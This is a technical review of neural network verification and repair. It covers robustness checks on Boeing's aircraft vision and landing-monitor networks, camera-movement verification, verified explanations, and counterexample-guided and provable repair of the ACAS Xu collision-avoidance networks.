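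The counterexample also doesn't show how far the error extends, because it is only one point in a box with 195,075 dimensions. Nobody compared the ten counterexamples to see whether they had anything in common. The team didn't attempt a repair, so the side effects of one are also unknown.

Boeing probably already had more useful examples than the violations found by small input changes, because a 20% false alarm rate means the network made the same kind of mistake on many unaltered photographs. Engineers could sort those photographs by distance, lighting or type of vehicle and look for patterns.

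### Adding the counterexample to the training set

Kouvaros and colleagues suggest adding counterexamples to the training set to make the network more robust, but they didn't try it. If Boeing added the altered picture with the label "vehicle" and retrained, the network would probably classify that picture correctly. This would show little about its robustness, because a different combination of small changes to the same photograph might still produce an error.

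Running Venus again could show whether the repair worked for that photograph, if it finished in time. Retraining changes the weights, which invalidates the earlier proofs, so the team would have to repeat those too. To show that the repair generalises, they would need proofs for a higher share of the photographs not used in the retraining.

They would also need to check for drawdown, especially on aeroplanes. Retraining would push the network towards higher confidence in "vehicle". If that confidence also rose for aeroplanes, the network could raise fewer false alarms but would get worse at its main task for Boeing, which is detecting unfamiliar objects.

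### A landing monitor that may have been right

The second network has only eight inputs: the position (two coordinates), heading and speed of a landing aircraft, and the same four values for another vehicle, called the intruder. It has two hidden layers of 128 neurons and outputs a probability of collision. If the probability exceeds 0.75 for any intruder, the aircraft abandons the landing and goes around to try again. Boeing trained the network on simulated runs in a 10 by 10 km square, labelling each sample by whether the run ended in a collision.

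The network ends in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Venus can't handle sigmoids, so the team applied the threshold to the sigmoid's input instead. The sigmoid reaches 0.75 when its input is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, so Venus only had to compare the value before the sigmoid with 1.1.

The robustness checks used 50 safe cases and 50 collision cases that the network had predicted correctly. Within a radius ε of each case, the predicted probability of collision had to stay at or below 0.75 for safe cases and at or above 0.75 for collision cases. Venus resolved every check in under a second. All 50 safe cases were robust at every radius up to 1.5. Two of the collision cases failed at every radius from 0.05 to 0.5, three failed at ε = 1, and five failed at ε = 1.5.

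Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that the larger radii include situations where no collision would happen. For example, an intruder moving at 10 m/s might be 200 m from the point where its path crosses the runway, and due to reach it in 20 seconds, at the same time as the aircraft. At 9 m/s, the intruder would arrive about 2.2 seconds later, when an aircraft moving at 40 m/s would be almost 90 m past the crossing. The network should then lower its prediction, but the property counts that correct answer as a violation.

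This explanation fits the three cases that fail only at ε = 1 or above. It fits the other two less well, because they already fail at 0.05. The network's original prediction for those two may have been barely above 0.75. The threshold also makes the test stricter for collision cases, whose predicted probability must stay above 0.75, than for safe cases, whose probability can rise from near 0 to 0.75 without failing.

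Boeing could have tested the suspicion directly, because the simulator that produced the training labels can also label a counterexample. Intruders in the simulator behave partly at random, so each counterexample would need many runs. If most runs ended in a collision, the network would be wrong and the counterexample would be worth adding to the training data. If few did, the property would need changing. The study reports no such runs. The altered vehicle picture has no comparable simulator, so a person has to judge its correct label.

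### One input at a time, and one radius for all of them

A real failure would more likely affect one sensor than all of them, so the team also changed each input separately. With 50 collision cases and ε = 1, changing the intruder's speed produced violations in three cases, while changing each of the other seven inputs produced a violation in one. Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that predictions seem less robust to changes in the intruder's speed, and again suggest that a slower intruder may avoid the collision.

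Three failures against one is very weak evidence. The verdicts on these 50 cases are exact, but the cases are a small sample of the collisions the monitor might encounter. Three failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 17%, and one in 50 with a rate of up to about 11%. Speed also had the highest of the eight counts, and the highest of eight will often stand out a little by chance.

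The inputs are also hard to compare because the same ε limited the change in positions, headings and speeds, which have different units, and the study doesn't state those units or any rescaling. All the safe cases were robust at ε = 1, so Boeing can't have scaled every input to run from 0 to 1. With that scaling, ε = 1 would have covered every possible configuration, including the 50 collision cases.

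If the inputs were in ordinary units, ε = 1.5 could mean a negligible shift of 1.5 m on a 10 km square. For a heading, it could mean 1.5 degrees, or 86 degrees if the network uses radians. In the example above, moving the intruder by 1 m changes its arrival time by 0.1 seconds, while changing its speed by 1 m/s changes the arrival time by about 2 seconds. A correct monitor could look more sensitive to speed for this reason alone.

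Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that programs often rescale inputs before the network receives them, and that the standard file format for properties doesn't record this step. The step is therefore easy to overlook, and the verifier can end up checking a different property from the one the engineer intended. Their platform lets engineers write such calculations into the property, then builds them into the network it passes to the verifier.

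Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, class local robustness as a geometric property, one that does not refer to what the data mean. They also argue that a property should cover only inputs that can occur in operation, though nobody has a precise definition of that set for most data. The set is easier to define for the landing monitor, because its engineers could give each input its own radius, based on the known error of each sensor, and exclude impossible speeds and positions. A violation would then mean that a plausible sensor error can cancel a go-around.

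### Measuring distance by camera movement

For images, engineers can replace the pixel radius with a limit on how far the camera moves. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, May 2026) presented a way to do this for flat scenes such as road signs and runway markings. The team came from Joby Aviation, which develops electric aircraft, and Safe Intelligence, a verification company. The team used an extended version of Venus, and two of its members had worked on the Boeing study.

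A small movement of the camera can change pixels a great deal. When a camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel now at horizontal distance u from the image centre shows what was previously at distance

u₀ = f · (f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ),

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, a turn of 1° shifts the centre of the picture by about 9 pixels. Along the edge of a runway marking, some pixels would go from black to white, which is far outside a radius of 0.01. A pixel radius large enough to include the new view would also include an enormous number of images that no camera could take.

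The formula is one case of a homography, the mapping between two views of a flat surface. As the angle changes, each pixel's value follows a curve. Durand and colleagues sample each curve at several angles and fit straight lines above and below it. The curve might cross these lines between samples, so they use its Lipschitz constant to calculate how far it could cross, then shift the lines by that amount. They give Venus the lines for all pixels, with the angle as a shared variable. This roughly preserves how the pixels change together, which a separate minimum and maximum for each pixel would not.

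They tested 100 images from each of three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table gives the share of images for which Venus proved that the class stays the same.

| Camera movement | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
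| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

For the digits, the certified share under yaw (turning left or right) fell from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°. The team also checked a network that judges whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. Venus certified only 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of 1°. Boeing's engineers could compare these shifts and rotations with the vibration of a camera mount, which they can't do with a pixel radius.

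These movements are also much larger than those in the verification competition's camera-movement problem set, where the camera moves by 0.00001 m or turns by 0.00025° (Kaulen et al.).

The network may still be right about an image that Venus fails to certify, because pixels can vary within the gap between the upper and lower lines, and 178 of the traffic sign checks ran out of time. The movements for digits and photographs are also somewhat artificial, since those pictures came without camera data and the team had to choose a focal length. A moved camera also sees things outside the original frame. For yaw up to 2.5°, Venus certified 34% of photographs when the missing strip was filled with black and 42% when it was filled with a mirror image of the picture.

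A real violation is much easier to act on than a list of pixel changes. An engineer can render the view at the reported angle to confirm the error, point a real camera the same way, collect training pictures over that range of angles, or fit a stiffer camera mount. The correct output is also easier to determine. A sign seen from 3° to the side should get the same label, while a network that estimates an aircraft's heading should change its estimate by exactly 3°.

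The method would only partly suit Boeing's obstacle classifier. The calculation for a shifted camera assumes a flat scene with nothing blocking the view, but people and vehicles stand up from the ground. The formula for a camera that only rotates holds for scenes of any shape, though. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, apply a similar idea to whole control systems. They map each possible state of a vehicle to the images its camera could record, then calculate where the controller could take the vehicle.

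### Proving which inputs a decision depends on

A verifier can also show which inputs matter to a decision. In this field, an explanation is a set of inputs that, when held at their values, guarantee that the class won't change even if all the other inputs change by up to ε. The usual procedure starts with every input fixed and tries freeing them one at a time. At each step, the verifier checks whether changing all the freed inputs together could alter the class. If it could, the newly freed input is fixed again and becomes part of the explanation; otherwise it stays free.

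Kouvaros and colleagues' test of single inputs gives part of this information. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) proves that any input that can change the decision alone belongs to every explanation. But the test misses inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose changing the intruder's speed can cancel a collision warning, and so can changing both headings together, but changing either heading alone can't. The test would find only the speed. A full explanation must also include one of the headings, because it needs at least one input from every combination that can change the decision. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves this rule for changes limited to a distance ε.

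One decision can have several explanations, and the order in which the procedure frees the inputs determines which one it finds. Finding the smallest is intractable for neural networks in general, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, so most methods find a set from which no input can be dropped. For the landing monitor, Venus could find the smallest by testing all 256 subsets of the eight inputs, which would take under five minutes at less than a second per check. An engineer could do this for each of the five failing cases to see whether they depend on the same inputs.

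Images are much harder. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses networks with up to 230,000 ReLUs, roughly the scale of Boeing's classifier. The standard procedure adds an input to the explanation whenever the verifier runs out of time. On three images of digits, it took about four hours per image and produced explanations averaging 452 of 784 pixels, all included because the verifier timed out.

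De Palma and colleagues instead put undecided pixels in a separate group and let them keep varying, which makes it easier for the verifier to find counterexamples for later pixels. The average time fell to 74 minutes, and the method found counterexamples for 207 pixels, with another 249 undecided. The explanation is slightly larger, but an engineer can see which pixels provably matter. It still covers more than half of the picture, so the engineer may not recognise anything in it. Boeing's images have 65,025 pixels, and checking them one at a time at the speed of the 2021 proofs would take about five years.

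When an explanation does pick out a recognisable region, it can show that the network relied on the wrong part of the image. *VeriX* (2022) describes explanations for aircraft taxiing images in which the network relied mainly on the centreline, as it should, but also on the bottom middle of the picture. If the explanation for a vehicle were mostly background, Boeing could collect pictures of vehicles against other backgrounds.

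A list of inputs is less helpful for the landing monitor, where a collision depends on the combination of positions and speeds. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for producing conditions that relate inputs to one another. The method starts from a proof that a given input can't receive a different class, then uses Craig interpolation to extract a more general condition that still guarantees the class. For a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 inputs, one such condition links age and cholesterol.

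This took 0.04 seconds per patient and gave an average of 51 inequalities. Simplifying them took another 17 seconds and left about four. But the heart network has only 50 hidden neurons, and simplification timed out on an image network with 200. The landing monitor has 256, so its engineers might get a valid condition that is too long to read. A short condition would let them check whether the monitor has learned something sensible about arrival times.

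*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) considers one dangerous mistake at a time, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. Its method ranks pixels by how strongly they affect the score of the dangerous class. It then searches for the largest number of pixels, counted from the top of the ranking, that can all change by ε without the network choosing that class. On traffic signs, the method took 47 seconds per image and selected an average of 31 pixels, compared with 1,536 seconds and 765 pixels for VeriX.

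VeriX's pixels must stay fixed to guarantee the class, whereas those in Wang and colleagues' set are allowed to change. A smaller set is therefore a weaker guarantee in their method, although they treat it as an advantage. Their set also depends on the ranking, and pixels outside it may still be able to cause the mistake. Even so, focusing on a chosen error would suit Boeing's classifier. A vehicle reported as an open object is only a false alarm, but an unfamiliar obstacle classified as a vehicle defeats the purpose of the system. Engineers with two hours of computing time per image would do better to use it on the second error.

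## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks: repair in a loop with a verifier

Kouvaros and colleagues suggested retraining Boeing's networks on counterexamples but didn't try it. Other researchers have done this kind of retraining many times on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype of the system uses 45 small neural networks, which have become a common test case for verification and repair.

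### From a table of scores to 45 networks

ACAS Xu's designers computed scores in advance for each of five advisories in millions of possible encounters between two aircraft, and stored the scores in a table. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a thinned-out version takes over 2 GB, which is too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian et al. trained neural networks to reproduce the thinned-out table, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

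Seven values describe each encounter. Five describe the situation seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The sixth is the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the seventh is the previous advisory. In the version that researchers verify, the last two values select one of the 45 networks and the first five are its inputs.

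Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and about 13,300 parameters. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no avoiding turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5° per second and a strong one is 3°. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

### A rule that identifies the wrong output

The ten safety properties that researchers usually check come from *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks. The second, φ2, applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the drone at 1,145 feet per second or more. In these cases, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest of the five scores, which would make it the least recommended action.

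φ2 covers the 36 networks for encounters in which the previous advisory was a turn. Of these, 34 break it, and Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, set out to repair them all.

These counterexamples are much easier to read than a list of pixel changes. In one, the drone is flying at 1,185 feet per second and the intruder is almost stationary, at 7.5 feet per second. An engineer can picture this and judge whether it could happen. It would be rare, because the drone is flying faster than sound at sea level and the intruder is moving more slowly than most aeroplanes can fly, but the intruder could be a balloon or a hovering drone.

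Unlike a proximity violation, a violation of φ2 also shows which output is wrong, because the score for "clear of conflict" is too high compared with the other four. Let f be the highest of the other four scores minus the "clear of conflict" score. The network violates φ2 wherever f is negative, and the magnitude of f is the size of the error. Retraining has to raise f to at least zero.

This still leaves a choice between lowering one score and raising another, and doesn't show which weights to change. The system's designers could look up the intended scores in their table, but outside researchers don't have it.

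### The repair loop

Let θ stand for all the weights of a network, and let f(θ, x) measure how well the network satisfies the property at input x, with negative values meaning a violation. Boetius and colleagues state repair as an optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ) subject to f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

X is the set of inputs that the property covers. J is a performance loss, which is low when the network still does its original job well. J could be the original training loss or the distance between the new weights and the old ones.

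X contains infinitely many inputs, so there are infinitely many constraints, and ordinary training can't handle them all. Counterexample-guided repair works with a finite list that grows by one in each round:

1. Run the verifier on the current network. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, take the counterexample xᵢ that it returns and add the constraint f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 to the list.
3. Retrain the network to minimise J while satisfying every constraint on the list.
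4. Go back to step 1.

After ten rounds, the retraining step constrains f at only ten inputs in X. It often fixes nearby inputs too, because f changes gradually, so if it is positive at one input, it is also positive close by. But if a solution only just satisfies the constraint at an input, f = 0 there and may be negative at neighbouring inputs, so the verifier has to check the whole of X again.

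If the loop ends and every round finds a global minimum of J, the result is also the best possible repair. The last round minimised J under only some of the constraints, so no network that satisfies all of them can have a lower J. Ordinary neural network training doesn't guarantee a global minimum.

### When the loop is certain to end

Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends for some simple models. If f is linear in x and X is a box or another shape with flat sides, the worst violation is always at a corner of X. X has a finite number of corners (32 for a box with five inputs), so if the loop keeps running, the verifier must eventually return the same corner twice. By then that corner's constraint is already on the list, so the network satisfies the property there. Since this is the worst point in X, the property holds everywhere and the loop stops.

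The proof for a single ReLU neuron is similar. As one input increases and the others stay fixed, the neuron's output either never falls or never rises. Starting from any worst point in a box, we can move each input in turn to one end of its range without making f larger. We end at a corner that is just as bad, so again there are only finitely many counterexamples to remove.

With an unbounded input set, the loop can run forever. One of their examples has a single weight θ and allows x to be any real number, with

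f(θ, x) = ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) − 1 and J(θ) = ReLU(−θ).

J is zero for every θ ≥ 0, so suppose training starts at θ = 0. The verifier can return x = 0, where f is −1. Raising θ to 1 removes this counterexample and keeps J at zero, so the repair does that. But then x = 1 is a counterexample, so the next repair raises θ to 2, and so on. Setting θ to −1 would satisfy the property for every x, but each repair moves θ further from −1.

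Both termination proofs require the verifier to return the worst counterexample, but most verifiers stop at the first one they find. Boetius and colleagues show that stopping there can also prevent the loop from ending, even for a linear model on a bounded set. Suppose the property is θ − x ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and J is the absolute value of θ. The worst counterexample is x = 1, and removing it gives the correct answer, θ = 1, in one round. A verifier that returns any counterexample could produce 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, continuing towards 1/2. Each round raises θ just enough to remove the latest counterexample, so θ never passes 1/2.

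They left open whether the loop always ends for neural networks with bounded input sets, even when the verifier returns the worst counterexample. This case matters most in practice because it includes local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties. Even φ2, which sets no upper limit on distance, is bounded because the networks only accept distances within a fixed range. The corner argument doesn't apply here because a network's worst point can be anywhere in the box and can move after each retraining. The unbounded example doesn't apply either, because counterexamples in a bounded set can't go to infinity. Another approach, which solves for new weights on whole linear regions, guarantees that repair ends, but only for two-dimensional input sets.

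Requiring a small margin gives some reason to expect the loop to end. Suppose each round makes f at least 0.0001 at every listed counterexample, and the slope of f never exceeds L. Then each new counterexample must be more than 0.0001/L away from all the earlier ones, and a bounded set has room for only finitely many such points. In the example with θ − x, the loop would end within 10,000 rounds whichever counterexamples the verifier returned. The software that Boetius and colleagues used has a margin of 0.0001. However, retraining could make the network steeper in every round, and with five inputs the number of points could be enormous, so this guarantees little in practice.

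### SpecRepair

That software is SpecRepair, which Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) presented in *SpecRepair*. It turns the constraints into penalties, so that ordinary training can handle them. The loss becomes

J(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −f(θ, xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the counterexamples found so far. A counterexample adds nothing to the loss once the network satisfies the property there. Each penalty weight μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles whenever its counterexample survives a round of training. To save time, SpecRepair first searches for counterexamples with a falsifier and only runs the slower verifier when the falsifier finds nothing more.

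Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared it with three other methods on 36 repair problems, with a three-hour limit for each. They measured how often the repaired network gave the same advisory as the original and how much its scores differed on average.

| Method | Repaired | Same advisory (median) | Score difference (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996 |
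| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 6.0 |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | – |

nRepair leaves the original network in place and sends the violating inputs to a modified copy. It took about 10 seconds per problem, while SpecRepair took several minutes, but it changed the scores enormously because it only tries to preserve the chosen advisory. The scores matter in their own right. As Julian and colleagues describe, ACAS Xu averages them over several possible positions of the intruder to allow for sensor error, and can also combine them when there are several intruders. A network with badly distorted scores could therefore give bad advice even if it ranks the advisories correctly for each single position.

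All 28 of SpecRepair's successes were repairs of φ2. It failed on the three other problems: φ7, φ8 and a combination of five properties on one network. φ7 covers the full range of every input and φ8 covers a much larger range of distances than φ2, so they may be harder to verify. The results are good evidence that the loop can repair φ2, but little evidence about whether it can repair other properties.

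### The worst counterexample or the first one found

Theoretical results on termination favour using the worst counterexample, so Boetius and colleagues tested whether this also works better in practice. They modified the ERAN verifier so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or continue until it found the worst one. The rest of the loop was the same.

Boetius and colleagues repaired all 34 networks that violated φ2 when they used the first counterexample found, but only 28 when they used the worst one, because they ran out of time on the other six. They report that using the first counterexample was faster for 97% of the networks and took about the same time for the one remaining network.

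The worst counterexamples led to fewer rounds of repair for 27 of the 34 networks (79%), while first-found counterexamples led to fewer for six (18%). Those six are probably the ones where the search for the worst counterexample ran out of time. If so, the worst counterexample was almost always more useful when both methods finished, but took too long to find for those six networks. ERAN splits the input set into pieces and can stop as soon as it finds a violation in one of them, but to find the worst violation it has to examine every piece that might contain a worse one.

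The earlier SpecRepair study concluded instead that more severe counterexamples lead to more successful repairs. But its counterexamples came from a falsifier, which can look for a severe violation without proving that it is the worst. The two findings are compatible, because a severe counterexample is worth finding if the search takes little computation.

Finding counterexamples faster doesn't always make the whole repair much faster, though. On ACAS Xu, SpecRepair's falsifier was about ten times as fast as the first-found verifier, but combining the two saved less time overall because the falsifier's counterexamples sometimes led to extra rounds or made the final verification slower. The combination also repaired all 34 networks. A second falsifier, which follows the network's gradient, generally found no counterexamples on ACAS Xu, but it was part of the fastest method in 70% of cases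 on a network that classifies handwritten digits.

Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of an endless loop in their experiments. Repair failed either because it reached the time limit or because retraining couldn't remove the counterexamples it was given. The sequences that keep the loop from ending seem to be rare in practice, although 34 networks and one property are too few to establish this for ACAS Xu in general.

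### The same loop on local robustness

Both studies also used the same loop to repair proximity violations in image classifiers. Here f is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the perturbation radius is 0.03.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues started with a digit classifier that was 97.8% accurate. They repaired it separately for each of 100 images and succeeded every time. Median accuracy after repair was 96.0%, and the lowest was 69.3%. Repairing ten neighbourhoods at once worked in all ten attempts but reduced median accuracy to 93.1%. With 25 at once, three of four attempts succeeded. Since a single repair typically lowered accuracy by almost two percentage points, making a classifier robust around thousands of images this way would sacrifice a lot of accuracy.

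For a classifier of small colour photographs, 88 of 100 single-image repairs succeeded, and accuracy rose from 58.6% to a median of 69.6%. The extra training probably explains much of this rise, since the original network was far from accurate.

Boetius and colleagues had better results with a different digit classifier, which they repaired for 50 separate groups of 25 images. The first-found approach succeeded for every group and the worst-counterexample approach for 48, and median accuracy stayed at about 97%. They used a smaller initial penalty, 1/16 instead of 1, which may have helped preserve accuracy. Neither study measured whether the network also became more robust around images outside the repaired group.

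### What "preserved behaviour" means without the training data

The original ACAS Xu training data aren't public, so both studies generated random inputs, ran the original network on them, and used its scores as the correct answers for retraining. The loss J is therefore lower when the repaired network matches the original, including on any mistakes that φ2 doesn't cover.

The accuracy figures have the same problem. A figure of 99.5% measures how often the repaired network agrees with a network known to be faulty, not how often either gives the advice in the table. In one of Julian and colleagues' early experiments, a network trained with their preferred loss matched the table's turning advisories only 90% to 94% of the time.

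Even 99.5% agreement isn't as good as it sounds. If the inputs range up to the limits used in φ7 (60,760 feet and 1,200 feet per second), φ2 covers only about 0.02% of the possible encounters. Repair changed the advice in about 0.5% of the sampled encounters, roughly 25 times that share. In principle, repair didn't have to change any advice, because φ2 restricts the highest score and the system follows the lowest. Nearly all of these changes are therefore side effects, and some could be harmful. Random inputs also give no extra weight to close encounters, where a wrong turn matters most.

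After repair, network N₂,₇ satisfied φ2, and Bauer-Marquart and colleagues counted it as a success, but it chose the same advisory as the original on only 14.5% of inputs. Its scores differed from the original's by just 0.15 on average. Many encounters probably have two advisories with almost equal scores, so a tiny shift can change which one is lowest. When Boetius and colleagues repaired the same network again, agreement with the original was 14.5% using the falsifier's counterexamples and 99.5% using the verifier's. The average score difference was about the same, and a verifier that checks only φ2 would accept both repaired networks.

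HorizontalCAS, an open-source system modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu, allows a better test because its score table is public. In *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, a master's thesis from the University of Padua, Muraro trained 40 networks on this table and repaired them in a similar loop. For each counterexample, Muraro calculated the smallest change to the five scores that would satisfy the property, then added ten slightly varied copies of the corrected example to the training set. The network then trained for one more pass through the data before the next verification.

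When repaired for six properties at once, all 40 networks passed verification after an average of 14 rounds. Their accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points. (The thesis gives this as 0.0129 percentage points, but its tables show that the figure is a fraction.) The worst-affected network's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 91.4%. There was no comparison with the same amount of extra training without counterexamples, so some of the loss may not come from the repairs.

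Two other properties partly contradicted the table. The loop still produced networks that obeyed them, but it took about 45 rounds on average, compared with between 2 and 13 for the properties that needed repair and fitted the table better. An unusually slow repair may therefore be a useful warning that the property and the training data disagree, but someone has to decide which is right.

Each of these properties concerns a single advisory. A network could satisfy all of them and still steer the drone into danger over many time steps, as *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found for the original networks.

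### How hard repair is in general

We can easily check a proposed counterexample for a ReLU network by running the network on it. Finding one is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as networks grow. Repair looks harder, because even checking that new weights work requires proving that no counterexample remains.

Wurm (September 2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, makes this more precise. The question is whether changing at most k weights, within permitted limits, can make a property hold for every input in a given set. Wurm proves two results:

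- If the new weights must come from a finite grid of values, the problem belongs to a class called Σ₂ᴾ. This class contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible response?", where the choices and responses are finite and each combination is easy to check. The proof is short: guess the new weights, and what remains is an ordinary verification problem.
- If the new weights can be any real numbers within the limits, the problem belongs to ∃∀ℝ, a similar class for questions about real numbers and polynomials. Polynomials appear because an unknown weight in one layer multiplies a value that depends on unknown weights in earlier layers. In verification the weights are known, so these products don't arise.

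Both results are upper limits on the difficulty of repair. Wurm conjectures that repair is also complete for each class, meaning as hard as any problem in it, but hasn't proved this, so repair might be easier. It can't be easier than verification in the worst case, though, because the two problems are the same when k = 0.

A related question is whether some input, combined with small errors in the weights, can produce an unsafe output. Wurm proves that this question is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of questions about whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is true even for networks with no ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are known. So unknown weights can make a problem much harder, but this doesn't prove the conjecture about repair, because repair requires weights that work for every input.

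The distinction between a grid and real numbers also matters for software. Wurm points out that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round the result, and argues that they should state whether they solve the problem over the grid or over the real numbers. Rounding could bring back a violation, so engineers should verify the rounded network that they will use.

A finite grid would also guarantee that the repair loop ends, if each round either finds weights that satisfy all the constraints so far or proves that none exist. Each counterexample permanently rules out the weights that produced it, and a finite grid contains only finitely many combinations of weights. But that number is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice, since a single 32-bit weight has about four billion possible values and an ACAS Xu network has about 13,300 weights and constants.

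## SqueezeNet, fogged digits and text classifiers: repair by solving for new weights

The ACAS Xu repair loop alternates between training and verification, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will find a repair. Other researchers write down inequalities that the new weights must satisfy and solve for the weights directly. This is hard if several layers can change, because their unknown weights multiply one another. Changing only one layer avoids this problem. But changing even one layer's weights can switch neurons on or off, so that a different formula gives the output. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives a way to avoid this second problem.

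### Two copies of the network

Their method starts with two identical copies of the trained network. The first copy only determines which neurons are on. The second computes the output, but each of its neurons is on or off according to the matching neuron in the first copy, regardless of the sign of its own weighted sum. Together, the two copies produce the same output as the original network.

The repair then changes one layer of the second copy. The first copy stays as it was, so no neuron switches and the boundaries of the linear regions don't move. For any fixed input x, the output is now an affine function of the weight changes Δ:

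N′(x) = N(x) + J(x) · Δ,

where J(x) lists how fast the output changes with each weight in the layer. In an ordinary network this formula is only an approximation for small changes, but here it is exact for changes of any size.

A requirement such as "the score for fox squirrel must be higher than the score for sea lion" is therefore a linear inequality in Δ. A linear programming solver finds the smallest Δ that satisfies all the requirements, where size is either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change. If no change to that layer can satisfy them all, the solver proves it, and the engineer can try another layer.

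The method can also enforce a rule on a whole line or polygon of inputs, even though it contains infinitely many points. Within one linear region, the output changes at a constant rate along a line segment, so if both ends of the segment satisfy a linear requirement, every point between them does too. Likewise, if all the corners of a polygon within the region satisfy the requirement, so does every point inside it. Sotoudeh and Thakur cut the line or polygon along the region boundaries and repair the network at the ends or corners of the pieces. This works because the repair doesn't move the boundaries.

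### A jump in the toy network

The one-neuron network g(x) = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) was supposed to stay positive from 0 to 0.8, but it falls to −0.2 at 0.8. Linear programs can't include strict inequalities such as g(x) > 0, so suppose the output has to be at least 0.1.

The bend at 0.5 cuts the interval into two pieces, with corners at 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The corner at 0.5 counts twice because a different formula applies on each side. Let the repair change the neuron's weight by Δw and its constant by Δb. To the left of 0.5 the neuron is off, so the output is 1 whatever the changes are. To the right,

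g′(x) = 1 − 4·((1 + Δw)x − 0.5 + Δb).

The requirement at x = 0.8 is −0.2 − 3.2Δw − 4Δb ≥ 0.1, and just to the right of 0.5 it is 1 − 2Δw − 4Δb ≥ 0.1. The smallest total change that satisfies both is Δw = 0 and Δb = −0.075. The output to the right of 0.5 then becomes 3.3 − 4x, which equals the required minimum of 0.1 at x = 0.8.

But at x = 0.5 the output now jumps from 1 to 1.3. The first copy still turns the neuron on at 0.5, although the weighted sum in the second copy is −0.075 there. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) points out that this method makes networks discontinuous. A function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so repairing a proximity violation this way can create a smoothness violation, however large the allowed slope is.

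Changing the output layer instead never causes a jump, because the hidden neurons keep their original outputs. In the toy network, the smallest change to that layer raises the constant from 1 to 1.3, which is one of the three repairs made by hand earlier. Cutting the slope from 4 to 3 would disturb fewer inputs, but it counts as a change of 1 instead of 0.3. The repair that changes the weights least can therefore change the network's behaviour much more than necessary.

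### Three tasks against fine-tuning

Researchers measure drawdown and generalisation on inputs not used in the repair. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) calculate drawdown as the fall in accuracy on inputs that represent what the network had already learned, and generalisation as the rise in accuracy on inputs similar to the repaired ones. Measuring generalisation therefore requires deciding which inputs count as similar, which is easy only when the failures have something in common.

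Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the repair inputs alone until the network gets them all right. The table gives the results for the largest version of each task, with drawdown and generalisation in percentage points.

| Task | Method | Drawdown | Generalisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 photographs | Provable Repair, best layer | 5.3 | – | 8 min |
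| | Fine-tuning, two settings | 13.4 and 15.4 | – | 153 and 82 min |
| 100 fog lines | Provable Repair, layer 2 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 11 min |
| | Provable Repair, layer 3 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 s |
| | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3 s |
| | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 2 s |
| 10 ACAS Xu slices | Provable Repair | 0 | 94.7 | 21 s |
| | Fine-tuning | 11.9 | 96.0 | stopped after 78 min |

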